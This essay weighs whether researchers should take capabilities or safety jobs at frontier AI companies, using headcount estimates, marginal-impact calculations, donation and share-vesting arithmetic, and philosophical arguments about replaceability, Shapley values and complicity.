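According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*) counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, thirteen times as many as in the earlier count. OpenAI is unlikely to have expanded its safety staff that much within months, so the two counts probably define safety work differently. Replacing the earlier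 count's 85 company researchers with Olson's 373 raises the technical total to about 900.

The policy figure may be too high. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a staff member there said in a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of transformative AI.

At the other extreme, *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that 519,000 people in the United States were designing, training or deploying AI systems in March 2026. Few of them can be working on frontier models, because the four companies in Olson's count employed only about 11,000 people in all roles. The assumed figure of 10,000 capabilities researchers therefore also looks a little high, although Meta and the Chinese companies employ many more.

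| Field | Estimated people |
|---|---|
| AI development in the United States | 519,000 |
| Capabilities research at the frontier (assumed) | 10,000 |
| Technical safety research | 600 to 900 |
| AI policy, governance and advocacy | 500 |
| Independent evaluation (part of technical safety) | 100 |

The gap may be widening. Technical safety grew by about 21 percent a year, while a reader of the count thought capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40 percent.

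### One more person in a small field

Suppose a safety field of 1,000 people has the same elasticity, 0.4, as the capabilities field of 10,000. One more person then adds 0.04 percent to the safety field's progress, or 210 minutes a year, compared with 21 minutes in the capabilities field. Halving both figures to account for displacement leaves 105 minutes in safety and 10.5 in capabilities.

This tenfold advantage requires a year of progress in the small field to be worth as much as a year in the large one. That may be too generous, because ten times as many people get more done in a year. If the same amount of labour would produce equally valuable results in either field, the large field would achieve 10^0.4, or about 2.5 times as much. The small field's advantage would then be about fourfold:

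**10 / 10^0.4 = 10^0.6 ≈ 4**

The earlier example of lives saved and lost allows a more direct comparison with AI safety work. If a year of safety work lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the capabilities researcher's 10.5 minutes cause about 440 more expected deaths than they prevent, while a safety researcher who adds 105 minutes of safety work prevents about 16,400.

The safety job can save more lives than the capabilities job even when faster AI progress is good. If the whole safety field lowers the risk by half a point a year, the capabilities job saves about 380 lives on balance and the safety job about 8,200. The capabilities job saves more only if the field lowers the risk by less than about 0.07 points a year. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that safety research achieves almost nothing, may believe that, and for them it doesn't matter how few people work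 on safety.

The person must also be about equally good at both kinds of work. An expert in making thousands of chips work together may have little talent for designing safety tests. For someone only a tenth as productive in safety as in capabilities, the threshold rises from 0.07 points to about 0.37.

A small field may also lack room for newcomers. Safety research fellowships may produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than the number of people already in the field. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. If each extra junior applicant adds only a fifth of a job instead of half, the tenfold advantage falls to fourfold. If that applicant is also a third as productive in safety, it falls to about 1.3. An experienced researcher who can supervise others helps make room for newcomers, because a shortage of supervisors is one reason small organisations can't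 hire more juniors.

### Joining first and moving later

Many people hope to learn at a frontier company and then take their skills to safety work. One of 80,000 Hours' anonymous advisers supported this for people early in their careers. The adviser thought that the benefit of what a junior employee learns probably outweighs the harm from their contribution to capabilities, even on fairly pessimistic views of such work. Another adviser thought that areas such as robustness and continuous learning, which look like capabilities research today, might later prove critical to safety.

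80,000 Hours considers frontier AI companies among the best places to gain career capital, which it says can matter more than direct impact early in a career. But it is wary of using this argument to defend harmful work, because it can justify almost anything. It suggests first looking for a job that teaches the same skills without the harm.

How long the person has left to use the skills matters a great deal. Joining first is better for safety research only if:

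**years left after moving × gain in productivity × chance of moving > years left now**

The productivity gain is relative to someone who spent the same time in safety, since that person has been learning too. Suppose a researcher expects AI systems to take over safety research in five years and plans to spend two of them at a frontier company. If they are certain to move to safety afterwards, the job must make them 1.7 times as productive to make up for those two years. If the chance of moving is one half, the figure is 3.3. With 15 years instead of five, the figures are about 1.2 and 2.3. The early years of safety work may also be worth more than the later ones, because each newcomer adds less as the field grows.

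The chance of moving is easy to overestimate. The adviser who favoured joining early had noticed that people at these companies tend to come to believe that making AI safe will be fairly easy, and blamed much of this on motivated reasoning and conformity. The adviser also warned against staying in a comfortable capabilities job, collecting promotions and never getting around to safety. As a remedy, the adviser suggested spending some time inside the companies and some outside. Another adviser pointed out that faster AI progress also leaves less time to reach an influential position.

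Nobody seems to have systematically counted the people who move from capabilities to safety. Individual cases are easier to find, but not all of them are examples of that move. Bengio turned from deep learning research to AI safety after ChatGPT appeared, though he was not leaving a frontier company. Benton was already working on safety at Anthropic when he decided to join METR, and Coxon left the industry.

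Technical safety grew by about 300 people between 2022 and 2025, or 100 a year, which limits how many capabilities researchers can have moved into it. Even if all of that growth came from capabilities research, 1 percent of a capabilities field of 10,000 would have moved each year. Capabilities researchers who replaced departing safety researchers would raise that figure, but students and academics must have filled many of the new posts. Someone with a definite plan to move is more likely to do so than the average capabilities researcher, but a 50 percent chance would still be far above the usual rate.

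Job changes are common at the companies, but they are weak evidence of what a researcher could do elsewhere. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an essay on AI pay. Many of those who left may have gone to competitors. The essay also puts the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at only 0.8 years. This doesn't necessarily indicate rapid turnover, because Anthropic's research staff had also grown by about 150 percent. At that rate, three-fifths of the researchers would have joined within the past year even if nobody had left.

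### What a donation could fund

Capabilities researchers can also donate part of their pay to other causes. The staff of OpenAI's British arm received £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares in 2025, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. That is about £0.8 million in salary and £1.5 million in shares per person, a total roughly double the previous year's average. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026) reports that pay within the company varied enormously and that AI researchers received the most.

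The average cost per employee is not a typical offer. In the online discussion of Joe Carlsmith's 2025 move to Anthropic, a commenter put the company's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, less than half its average cost per employee in 2026.

Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year and donates 30 percent. If a safety researcher at a non-profit costs $200,000 a year, the $300,000 pays for one and a half positions. Some of the people hired would have worked in safety anyway, so after the usual discount of one half, the field gains three-quarters of a researcher. That adds about 160 minutes of safety progress a year, compared with 105 if the donor had moved into an average safety job. The donor also speeds up capabilities by 10.5 minutes, which is small compared with either figure.

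This favours donating only if safety organisations are short of money rather than people. If they already have money for posts they can't fill, another $300,000 may change little. A researcher who can earn $1 million may also be much better than the average safety researcher. Someone three times as productive would add 315 minutes by doing the work directly, about twice as much as the donation.

Donations from Anthropic's own staff could make money less scarce for organisations working to reduce AI risk. One employee wrote in the same discussion that the company matches donated shares three to one for early staff, up to half of their holdings, and one to one for later staff, up to a quarter. Many employees who want to reduce AI risk will probably support the same few organisations. If the shares hold their value, those organisations may soon need experienced researchers more than another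 donor.

A plan to earn for ten years and give later is also risky because pay may not stay high. 宁明亮Seerning argues that companies pay so much because certain skills are currently the bottleneck and because they fear losing people to competitors. If other skills become the bottleneck or the companies run short of cash, pay can fall even though the researcher is as good as before.

### Shares, silence and the cost of leaving

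Companies usually hand over shares gradually, which is called vesting. A researcher whose $4 million in shares vests evenly over four years would give up $3 million by leaving after one year, or $6 million if the share price had doubled. A successful company therefore becomes more expensive to leave, perhaps just as its models become more dangerous. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should because of these "golden handcuffs".

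Vested shares can also be hard to turn into money. Until a company goes public, employees may have to wait for it to arrange a sale. If a larger company hires away the leaders and key researchers instead of buying the company, ordinary employees' share options may become worthless. A donation that depends on such shares is much less certain than one from salary.

Shares also create a conflict of interest. In 2025, people debated whether Carlsmith should accept them. A critic argued that, as a basic precaution, nobody helping to design Claude's character should stand to lose a fortune if they concluded that further training was unsafe. Another Anthropic employee replied that shares hardly affected his own judgement, and that his colleagues and his stable, prestigious job probably influenced him more. Others answered that people don't notice everything that influences them.

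Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and could affect what he wanted as well as what he believed. He still planned to accept the shares for now, partly because he could donate the money and partly for his own security, freedom and family, but he promised to keep reconsidering. He also worried that if only safety staff had to give up shares without compensation, capabilities jobs would pay much better and might attract people who could have gone into safety.

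Paying safety staff the same total amount in cash would avoid that problem and answer much of the critic's objection, though some conflict would remain because people can also fear losing a large salary. One commenter saw an advantage in holding shares, because colleagues may find a warning more persuasive when the person giving it will lose money too. That might help inside a company, but outsiders can rarely tell what is in the company's financial interest, so they have more reason to trust someone with no stake.

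Exit agreements can also restrict what a person says after leaving. OpenAI's former non-disparagement agreements, which Kokotajlo refused to sign, barred departing staff from criticising the company and from revealing that the agreements existed. An applicant who looked for complaints by former staff could therefore have found few and wrongly concluded that few had any. OpenAI has ended the practice, but 80,000 Hours thinks a frontier company could still put pressure on people after they leave. Applicants should ask to see the terms for leaving before they accept an offer, when they are in a better position to negotiate.

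### What outside employers offer

Safety researchers at a frontier company can study stronger models than outsiders can, with more computing power and better tools. They also know more about how the models work and can consult the people who built them. This helps a lot in studying behaviour that appears only in the newest models, or in designing safeguards that the company will use. It matters less for theory and for some research on how models work internally, which one of the anonymous advisers thought did not depend much on access to the most capable models.

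Outside organisations offer independence. An evaluator at METR can report that a model is dangerous without harming their employer's sales, and the public has more reason to believe them than the model's developer. Benton moved there because he thinks it is important to show that independent checks are possible. Bengio's LawZero has no shareholders. He reported in October 2026 that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work. It can now afford substantial research, though frontier companies spend far more.

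Researchers outside the companies are usually freer to publish, but how much freer depends on the company contract. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before joining Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to write about his work there, but can write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said that social pressure and lack of time might still lead him to write less.

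Government institutes find it harder to recruit because they pay much less. A good researcher who would accept the lower salary may therefore be less likely to displace another candidate there than at Anthropic. The order of jobs can matter too. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may worry about an applicant's history at a frontier company, especially one who still owns shares in it. Someone who wants to join one of these bodies later may need to sell the shares first, and may not be able to in time.

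### Applied work in medicine and science

Some large firms employ researchers to apply AI to medicine or science, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold. This can be a middle option for someone who wants a big company's chips and colleagues but does not want to hasten transformative AI. 80,000 Hours lists AI companies that build useful medical products as alternatives to frontier companies, provided their work does not advance the frontier. One of its anonymous advisers thought that applying machine learning to a practical problem needs less scrutiny than making large models cheaper to train, because it mainly affects the problem itself and what the researcher learns.

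In an invented example, a medical AI team is developing a treatment that would save 50,000 lives a year. If one more researcher brings it forward by a day, that saves about 137 lives. If the treatment has only a 10 percent chance of working, the expected number is about 14.

By comparison, the capabilities researcher saves about 120 lives by making AI arrive 10.5 minutes sooner, if AI eventually prevents a tenth of all deaths. If each year that AI arrives sooner also adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, the medical job is far better, because it adds hardly any of that risk. If AI poses almost no danger, the capabilities job does more good, unless the medical team is unusually promising.

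Some jobs with medical titles still contribute to frontier AI. A team that improves a general-purpose model to answer doctors' questions may also make it better at other tasks, and a popular medical product brings in money for more chips. Applicants can ask whether the team trains its own general models and whether the company plans to use the team's methods elsewhere.

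## Credit and responsibility when many people contribute

The running calculation counts only the progress that would not have happened without the new researcher. That standard gives odd results when applied to everyone on a large project. If an AI system built by thousands of people caused a disaster, each of them might truthfully say that someone else would have done their part, and the standard would then imply that none of them made a difference.

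### Why individual impacts don't add up

Suppose Ana and Ben are working on a result worth 100 units. If either could produce it alone, each has a counterfactual impact of 0, because the other would still succeed. If the result needs both of them, each has a counterfactual impact of 100, because the absence of either would prevent it, and the two impacts add up to 200.

All these figures are correct, but they can't be treated as shares of the total, because each one measures what happens when one person leaves and the other stays.

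In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a way to divide the total credit among contributors. His method treats them as arriving one at a time and credits each person with whatever their arrival adds. A person's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of arrival.

| Order of arrival | Either is enough: Ana, Ben | Both needed: Ana, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, then Ben | 100, 0 | 0, 100 |
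| Ben, then Ana | 0, 100 | 100, 0 |
| Average | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit among contributors that meets four conditions Shapley thought reasonable. The shares add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal shares, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. The fourth condition is that if the same people work on two separate projects, each person's share of the combined value is the sum of their shares in the two.

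In the illustrative field of 10,000 equally productive researchers, each adds 21 minutes of progress a year at the margin, before any discount for displacement. Those contributions add up to only 40 percent of the year of progress the field produces. The Shapley value divides the whole year among the researchers, so each gets about 53 minutes, the same as the average impact.

But researchers are not the only contributors. If one company owned all the chips, and no research could happen without them, it would get five-sevenths of the credit and each researcher's share would fall to 15 minutes. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, found a similar problem in an invented vaccination campaign. For the same work, a charity that sent out reminders seemed to spend $0.40 per vaccination when he counted the government as one contributor and $2.20 when he counted it as ten agencies.

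### Choosing by shares of credit

Sempere argues that people should try to maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. In one of his examples, twenty people can either join a project that is worth 100 units and needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. Each person's counterfactual impact from joining seems to be 100, so people who maximise counterfactual impact would all join and produce 100 units in total. But each person's Shapley value from joining is only 5, an equal share of the 100, so people who maximise Shapley value would work separately and produce 200.

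This advice works only if all twenty people follow it. If the other 19 have committed to the joint project, a person who leaves for a larger share of the credit destroys 100 units to gain 10. If the others are working separately, joining the project achieves nothing, and counterfactual reasoning gives the right answer. The twenty people need a way to agree on a plan, and then they can simply compare 100 with 200.

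In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes how shares of credit can mislead. He imagines 100 miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. Your equal share of the miners' rescue would be 25 lives, which looks better than ten. But 110 people live if you go elsewhere, and only 100 if you join the miners' rescue.

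Counting only your share of the credit can also lead you to leave when you are needed. Suppose nobody can replace you on the platform, and you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the miners' rescue is still only 25, but if you leave to save the 50, all 100 miners die. In both cases you should do what saves the most people, whatever your share.

Shapley's own rule doesn't avoid the first error. With five possible rescuers, it would credit each with saving 20 miners, still more than ten. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues for Shapley values, but it quotes MacAskill: "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done". His view seems right for someone choosing a job.

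Shares of credit are more useful for dividing a reward or judging a record. A funder that paid Ana and Ben by counterfactual impact would pay them nothing in one case and twice the value of their work in the other. Sempere also considers an organisation with one post and several equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. With three applicants, the organisation gets 75 percent of the credit for the work and each applicant about 8 percent. With seven, the figures are 87.5 and 1.8 percent. (Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4, which are the figures for six.) By this measure, a company that creates a harmful job with many applicants bears most of the blame, and the applicants share the rest.

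### Small effects on many people

Parfit's rescue missions appear in a chapter on what he calls mistakes in moral mathematics. Another of these mistakes is ignoring tiny chances. An engineer would make it by dismissing a one-in-a-million chance each day that a nuclear reactor part will fail and cause a catastrophe. With many such parts in many reactors, people would soon have run that risk a million times.

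It is also a mistake to ignore small effects because a problem is large. Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (published in Polish as Glover, 2003). Saving one person from a famine does not end the famine, but it matters as much as saving one person anywhere else.

Some effects are too small for anyone to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a plate of 100 beans. In the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. A week later, the bandits have qualms, so each takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers are as hungry as after the first raid, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as Glover puts it in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

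Glover concludes that if 100 acts together cause a noticeable harm, each causes a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It applies where harm increases gradually, as when people use heaters during a power shortage and each one makes the blackout slightly longer. It does not apply to an election, where one more vote for a candidate who is already far ahead does not change who wins.

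Parfit's version has 1,000 torturers and 1,000 victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel (New Statesman, 2025), but together the torturers cause agony. Parfit thought an act could be wrong because it belonged to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone made nobody noticeably worse off.

In Jonathan Glover's example, 100 bandits each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' bowls. No villager notices what any one bandit takes, but together the bandits take all the food. The effect of one capabilities researcher is more like one bandit's theft than one vote in an election, which has a small chance of deciding the result, because the researcher speeds up progress by a few minutes for everyone alive. If the benefits and harms of AI grow with each improvement, it is a mistake to dismiss those minutes because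 nobody would notice them, just as it is a mistake for a bandit to dismiss the loss of one bean from each bowl.

Progress may also have thresholds. Suppose a company starts training its next model once its staff have found 100 improvements, and reaching that number brings the model's release forward by 100 days. A researcher who finds one improvement usually changes nothing, but has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the hundredth. On average, then, each improvement brings the release forward by one day. This kind of reasoning resolves many of the cases that Kagan (2011) describes, in which a group causes harm although no individual seems to make a difference.

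The average misleads someone who knows how close the threshold is. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise charity evaluators for assuming that benefits rise smoothly with the size of a project. The next improvement matters enormously if a company already has 99, but it may be worth nothing if the company has 20 and is about to abandon the project.

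### George and the weapons laboratory

The principle of divisibility does not settle what to do when someone else would do the same work. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George is a chemist in poor health who can't find work. His wife has to support the family, which strains her and harms their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably advance the research faster.

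A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's happiness, would tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams objected to this answer and to how obvious it seems to a utilitarian.

Williams's argument starts from the utilitarian view that only outcomes matter, not who brings them about. On that view, George is as responsible for weapons he fails to prevent as for weapons he makes, so what he ought to do depends on other people's plans. He should refuse the job if the keener chemist loses interest and accept it if the chemist applies again. But opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments on which George has built his life. Williams thought it absurd to ask him to set it aside whenever other people's plans change the calculation, because that would cut him off from his own convictions and so attack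 his integrity.

Williams argued that George's reluctance to take the job expresses a belief that the work is wrong, and that George can't treat this reluctance as just an unpleasant sensation while he still holds that belief. The argument is not about how bad George would feel, which a utilitarian can count but would give little weight.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, reply that the victims of the weapons have no reason to care about George's integrity. If more people die because he refuses, they are harmed so that he can avoid taking part. Glover adds that people can revise their moral feelings without losing their integrity. Someone disgusted by experiments on animals may decide, after thinking about the medical benefits, that the first reaction was excessive.

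Williams's argument is also weaker when more is at stake. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners but will free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought that George should refuse but that Jim should probably shoot. He gave no rule for deciding how many lives outweigh a person's commitments and said his argument did not by itself solve such dilemmas.

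The consequentialist answer relies on facts that George can't easily check. He has only his colleague's word that the other chemist will take the job and work harder. To slow the research, George must also do the job less well than his rival would, without getting fired. Glover thought this kind of pretence could make a person dishonest in the rest of their life, and that self-disgust could destroy the self-respect that moral behaviour depends on.

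A capabilities researcher who joins a company to keep out someone more reckless faces the same difficulty. The company hired the researcher to make its models more capable and will judge the researcher's work on that basis. A researcher who worked slowly on purpose would be deceiving colleagues, and one who did the job well would not delay capabilities progress.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

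Glover took seriously the weapons scientist's excuse that taking the job makes no difference, because he judged acts by their consequences. If the excuse is true, he can't call taking the job wrong for its effects.

Glover did not think it helped to reply, as people often do, "What if everyone did that?" He cited the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question must describe the whole situation, including how other people will behave. The question then becomes what would happen if every scientist took a weapons job that an equally good scientist would otherwise take, and the answer is again that nothing would change. Leaving out other people's behaviour can lead to disaster. A country might disarm because the world would be better if everyone did, and then be destroyed by a neighbour that kept its weapons.

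Glover preferred to look for effects that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who refuses weapons work may do useful research instead, while the person who takes the job might not have looked for such research. Refusing on principle can make weapons work less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. A public example can also lead others to follow, as when voters abandon a small party because others already have. Glover called these self-reinforcing effects spirals.

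These effects often favour refusing, but not always. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might influence nobody by refusing, and Glover accepted that such a person could be right to take the job.

Glover rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's declaration that lies may enter the world, but not through him. He thought people can admire someone who lives by that principle without agreeing that every decision based on it is right. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on his paper, points out a gap in his treatment of fairness. Glover objected to people who leave others with more work, but someone may think it unfair to enjoy the results of a joint effort without helping, even if no one else has to work harder.

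### MacAskill's defence of controversial careers

MacAskill applied similar reasoning to earning to give. His defence of morally controversial careers has four steps:

1. Many people want these jobs, so if one person refuses, another will do the same work.
2. Someone who does no more harm than the replacement makes nobody worse off.
3. The donations make other people better off.
4. Taking the job can therefore be better than taking a harmless job that pays less.

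His example is an engineer at an oil company who donates most of her pay. The company would emit just as much carbon dioxide without her. If she cares about the climate, she may reduce the company's emissions slightly. People harmed by climate change would want her to take the job, since they can only gain from it.

MacAskill's example of someone who did good through such work is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately badly, and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. MacAskill also cites Friedrich Engels, who hated his job in a capitalist family firm but used the pay to support Karl Marx. He thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing the job than he would have by refusing it. He argues that someone opposed to what an industry does may serve that commitment best by working there.

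The argument's first step is its weakest. If a hire adds half a researcher to the field, as in the running calculation, the company's work does go faster and some people may be worse off. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, criticised this kind of argument for ignoring the chain of further replacements.

MacAskill's second defence is that a job that does cause extra harm can still be justified if the harm is an unintended side effect and the good is much greater. He would not accept 100 unintended civilian deaths to save 101 other civilians. The researcher who donates $300,000 a year could pass this test. If a year of safety work lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the donation prevents about 25,000 expected deaths, far more than the job causes. But that comparison rests on assumptions, and a researcher who keeps the money can't use this defence.

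MacAskill also considers whether donors might burn out, fail to get a lucrative job or become corrupted by rich colleagues. He suggests they publicly promise to give or sign a legally binding pledge. He excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, to which he raises much stronger moral objections. People who think frontier companies are gambling with everyone's lives may see capabilities research as closer to those careers than to working in the oil industry.

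A post on the Uehiro Centre's blog warns that people can feel fully responsible for the good their donations do, but share responsibility for the harm with a whole industry, so the harm seems less personal. The post quotes a Wall Street veteran who believed that even if everyone who packaged mortgages for investors gave away all they had ever earned, it would not undo the damage.

### Joining in a shared wrong

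Some philosophers think people can be responsible for a harm even if they made no difference to it. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz defends this view in *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2010), a chapter of his book *Complicity*. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which he considers inhumane and militarily useless. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed out of it.

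Kutz argues that each airman, by intentionally doing his part in a joint attack, made the attack partly his own act. He is therefore accountable for what the group did, not just for what his own bombs added. This doesn't make each airman guilty of killing everyone who died. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, thinks that nobody should accuse the airmen of homicide, but that they owed the dead regret and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany. An airman who didn't care because he had not affected the number of deaths would be missing something important.

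On this view, a capabilities researcher who helps train a dangerous model shares responsibility for it, even if an equally good colleague would have taken the job. That follows only if training the model is wrong. If training it is a reasonable risk, joining the project is no more blameworthy than joining any other risky but worthwhile effort.

Few researchers intend a catastrophe, and some may not share their company's aims at all. Lawson (2013) therefore extends Kutz's principle to people who knowingly take part in a collective harm. On this view, an employee who recognises the danger could not escape responsibility by saying they only wanted an interesting job.

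One objection is that Kutz separates responsibility from causation too quickly. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither made a difference to whether he died, but it seems strange to say that neither helped cause his death. The airmen's bombs likewise helped burn Dresden, even if fewer would have been enough. Kutz may therefore only need to separate responsibility from making a difference. Gardner, another legal philosopher, who debated Kutz in 2005, goes further, arguing that accomplices do make a difference, through what the main wrongdoers do.

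Without some causal test, it is also hard to say where complicity stops. A company's cooks, shareholders and paying customers all knowingly support it. Most people would hold them less responsible than the staff who train its models, and the obvious reason is that they contribute less.

Complicity is also a poor guide to choosing between jobs. A safety researcher inside the company also takes part in its work, but may prevent more harm than someone who stays out. A person could reasonably accept some responsibility for a bad project to make it less bad. Kutz's argument gives that person a reason to keep asking whether they are succeeding, and to admit their part if the project goes wrong.

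### Deciding for everyone who reasons alike

Thousands of people with similar training read the same arguments about working at frontier companies. If one of them finds an argument convincing, others probably will too. Some decision theorists therefore think a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way.

The clearest example is a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. Two people in separate rooms each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they are exact copies facing the same choice, they will decide the same way, so each can expect the other to be loyal if they are loyal themselves. Causal decision theorists, who consider only what an act brings about, still recommend betrayal, because one copy's choice doesn't affect the other's. Their opponents reply that loyal copies reliably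 end up better off than copies who betray each other.

When each person's effect is small, treating the choice as a policy for everyone in the same position usually raises the stakes without changing the answer. If 1,000 researchers each decline a job that would have added 10.5 minutes of progress a year, together they slow the field by about a week a year, but they also give up 1,000 jobs. If declining is slightly good when one of them does it, it is about 1,000 times as good when all of them do.

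The excuse that someone else would take the job depends on how likely the other candidates are to refuse it. Suppose a company has five other equally good candidates who decide independently. If each has a 50 percent chance of refusing, all five will refuse only 3 percent of the time. If each has a 90 percent chance, the job stays empty 59 percent of the time. A person who expects the other candidates to share their doubts should therefore give less weight to being replaceable.

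Real candidates differ from one another. Those most likely to refuse are probably the people most worried about AI, while the next candidate may never have considered refusing. People who reason alike may also all decide to join. If every safety-minded researcher joins the same careful company, other companies, governments and non-profits lose people they need. Carlsmith worried about this before he joined Anthropic, and considered it a reason for others like him to think hard about where they would be most useful.

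Carlsmith also discussed whether it is permissible to work at an institution that one thinks does more harm than good. He starts from the assumption that a new employee will probably strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm too. Particular work can still have the opposite effect, though he thinks people must allow for bias when judging whether their own work does.

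Even a job with good effects might break a moral rule, or might be a bad policy if everyone who reasons the same way followed it. Carlsmith did not work through these questions in detail, and relied partly on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knew, including safety researchers at Anthropic, were right to work where they did. He was also clear that wanting to be part of the action is a bad reason to help build something dangerous. His intuition is about people who work on safety, so it gives a capabilities researcher much less support.

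Carlsmith considered the argument from correlated choices mainly as it applies to companies. If AI development is a prisoner's dilemma that everyone should avoid, perhaps Anthropic should stop and trust that others who reason alike will stop too. He thought this argument failed because some current and potential competitors seemed ready to develop AI whatever anyone else did. Their choices don't follow Anthropic's, so if Anthropic stopped, they would carry on without it. Some decision theories might imply that a company should act as those rivals would if they had wiser aims, but he found that less natural.

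Altman and Musk later backed the call to slow down, so some rivals may be more willing to cooperate than Carlsmith assumes. But public support is easy to give and doesn't show that either company would slow down without a binding agreement.

Researchers at competing companies may be more like one another than their employers are, and this was probably true of many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. They could also link their choices openly, each promising to refuse certain work once a set number of colleagues had made the same promise. Nobody would then have to guess how many others reason the same way, and even a causal decision theorist could have a reason to sign.
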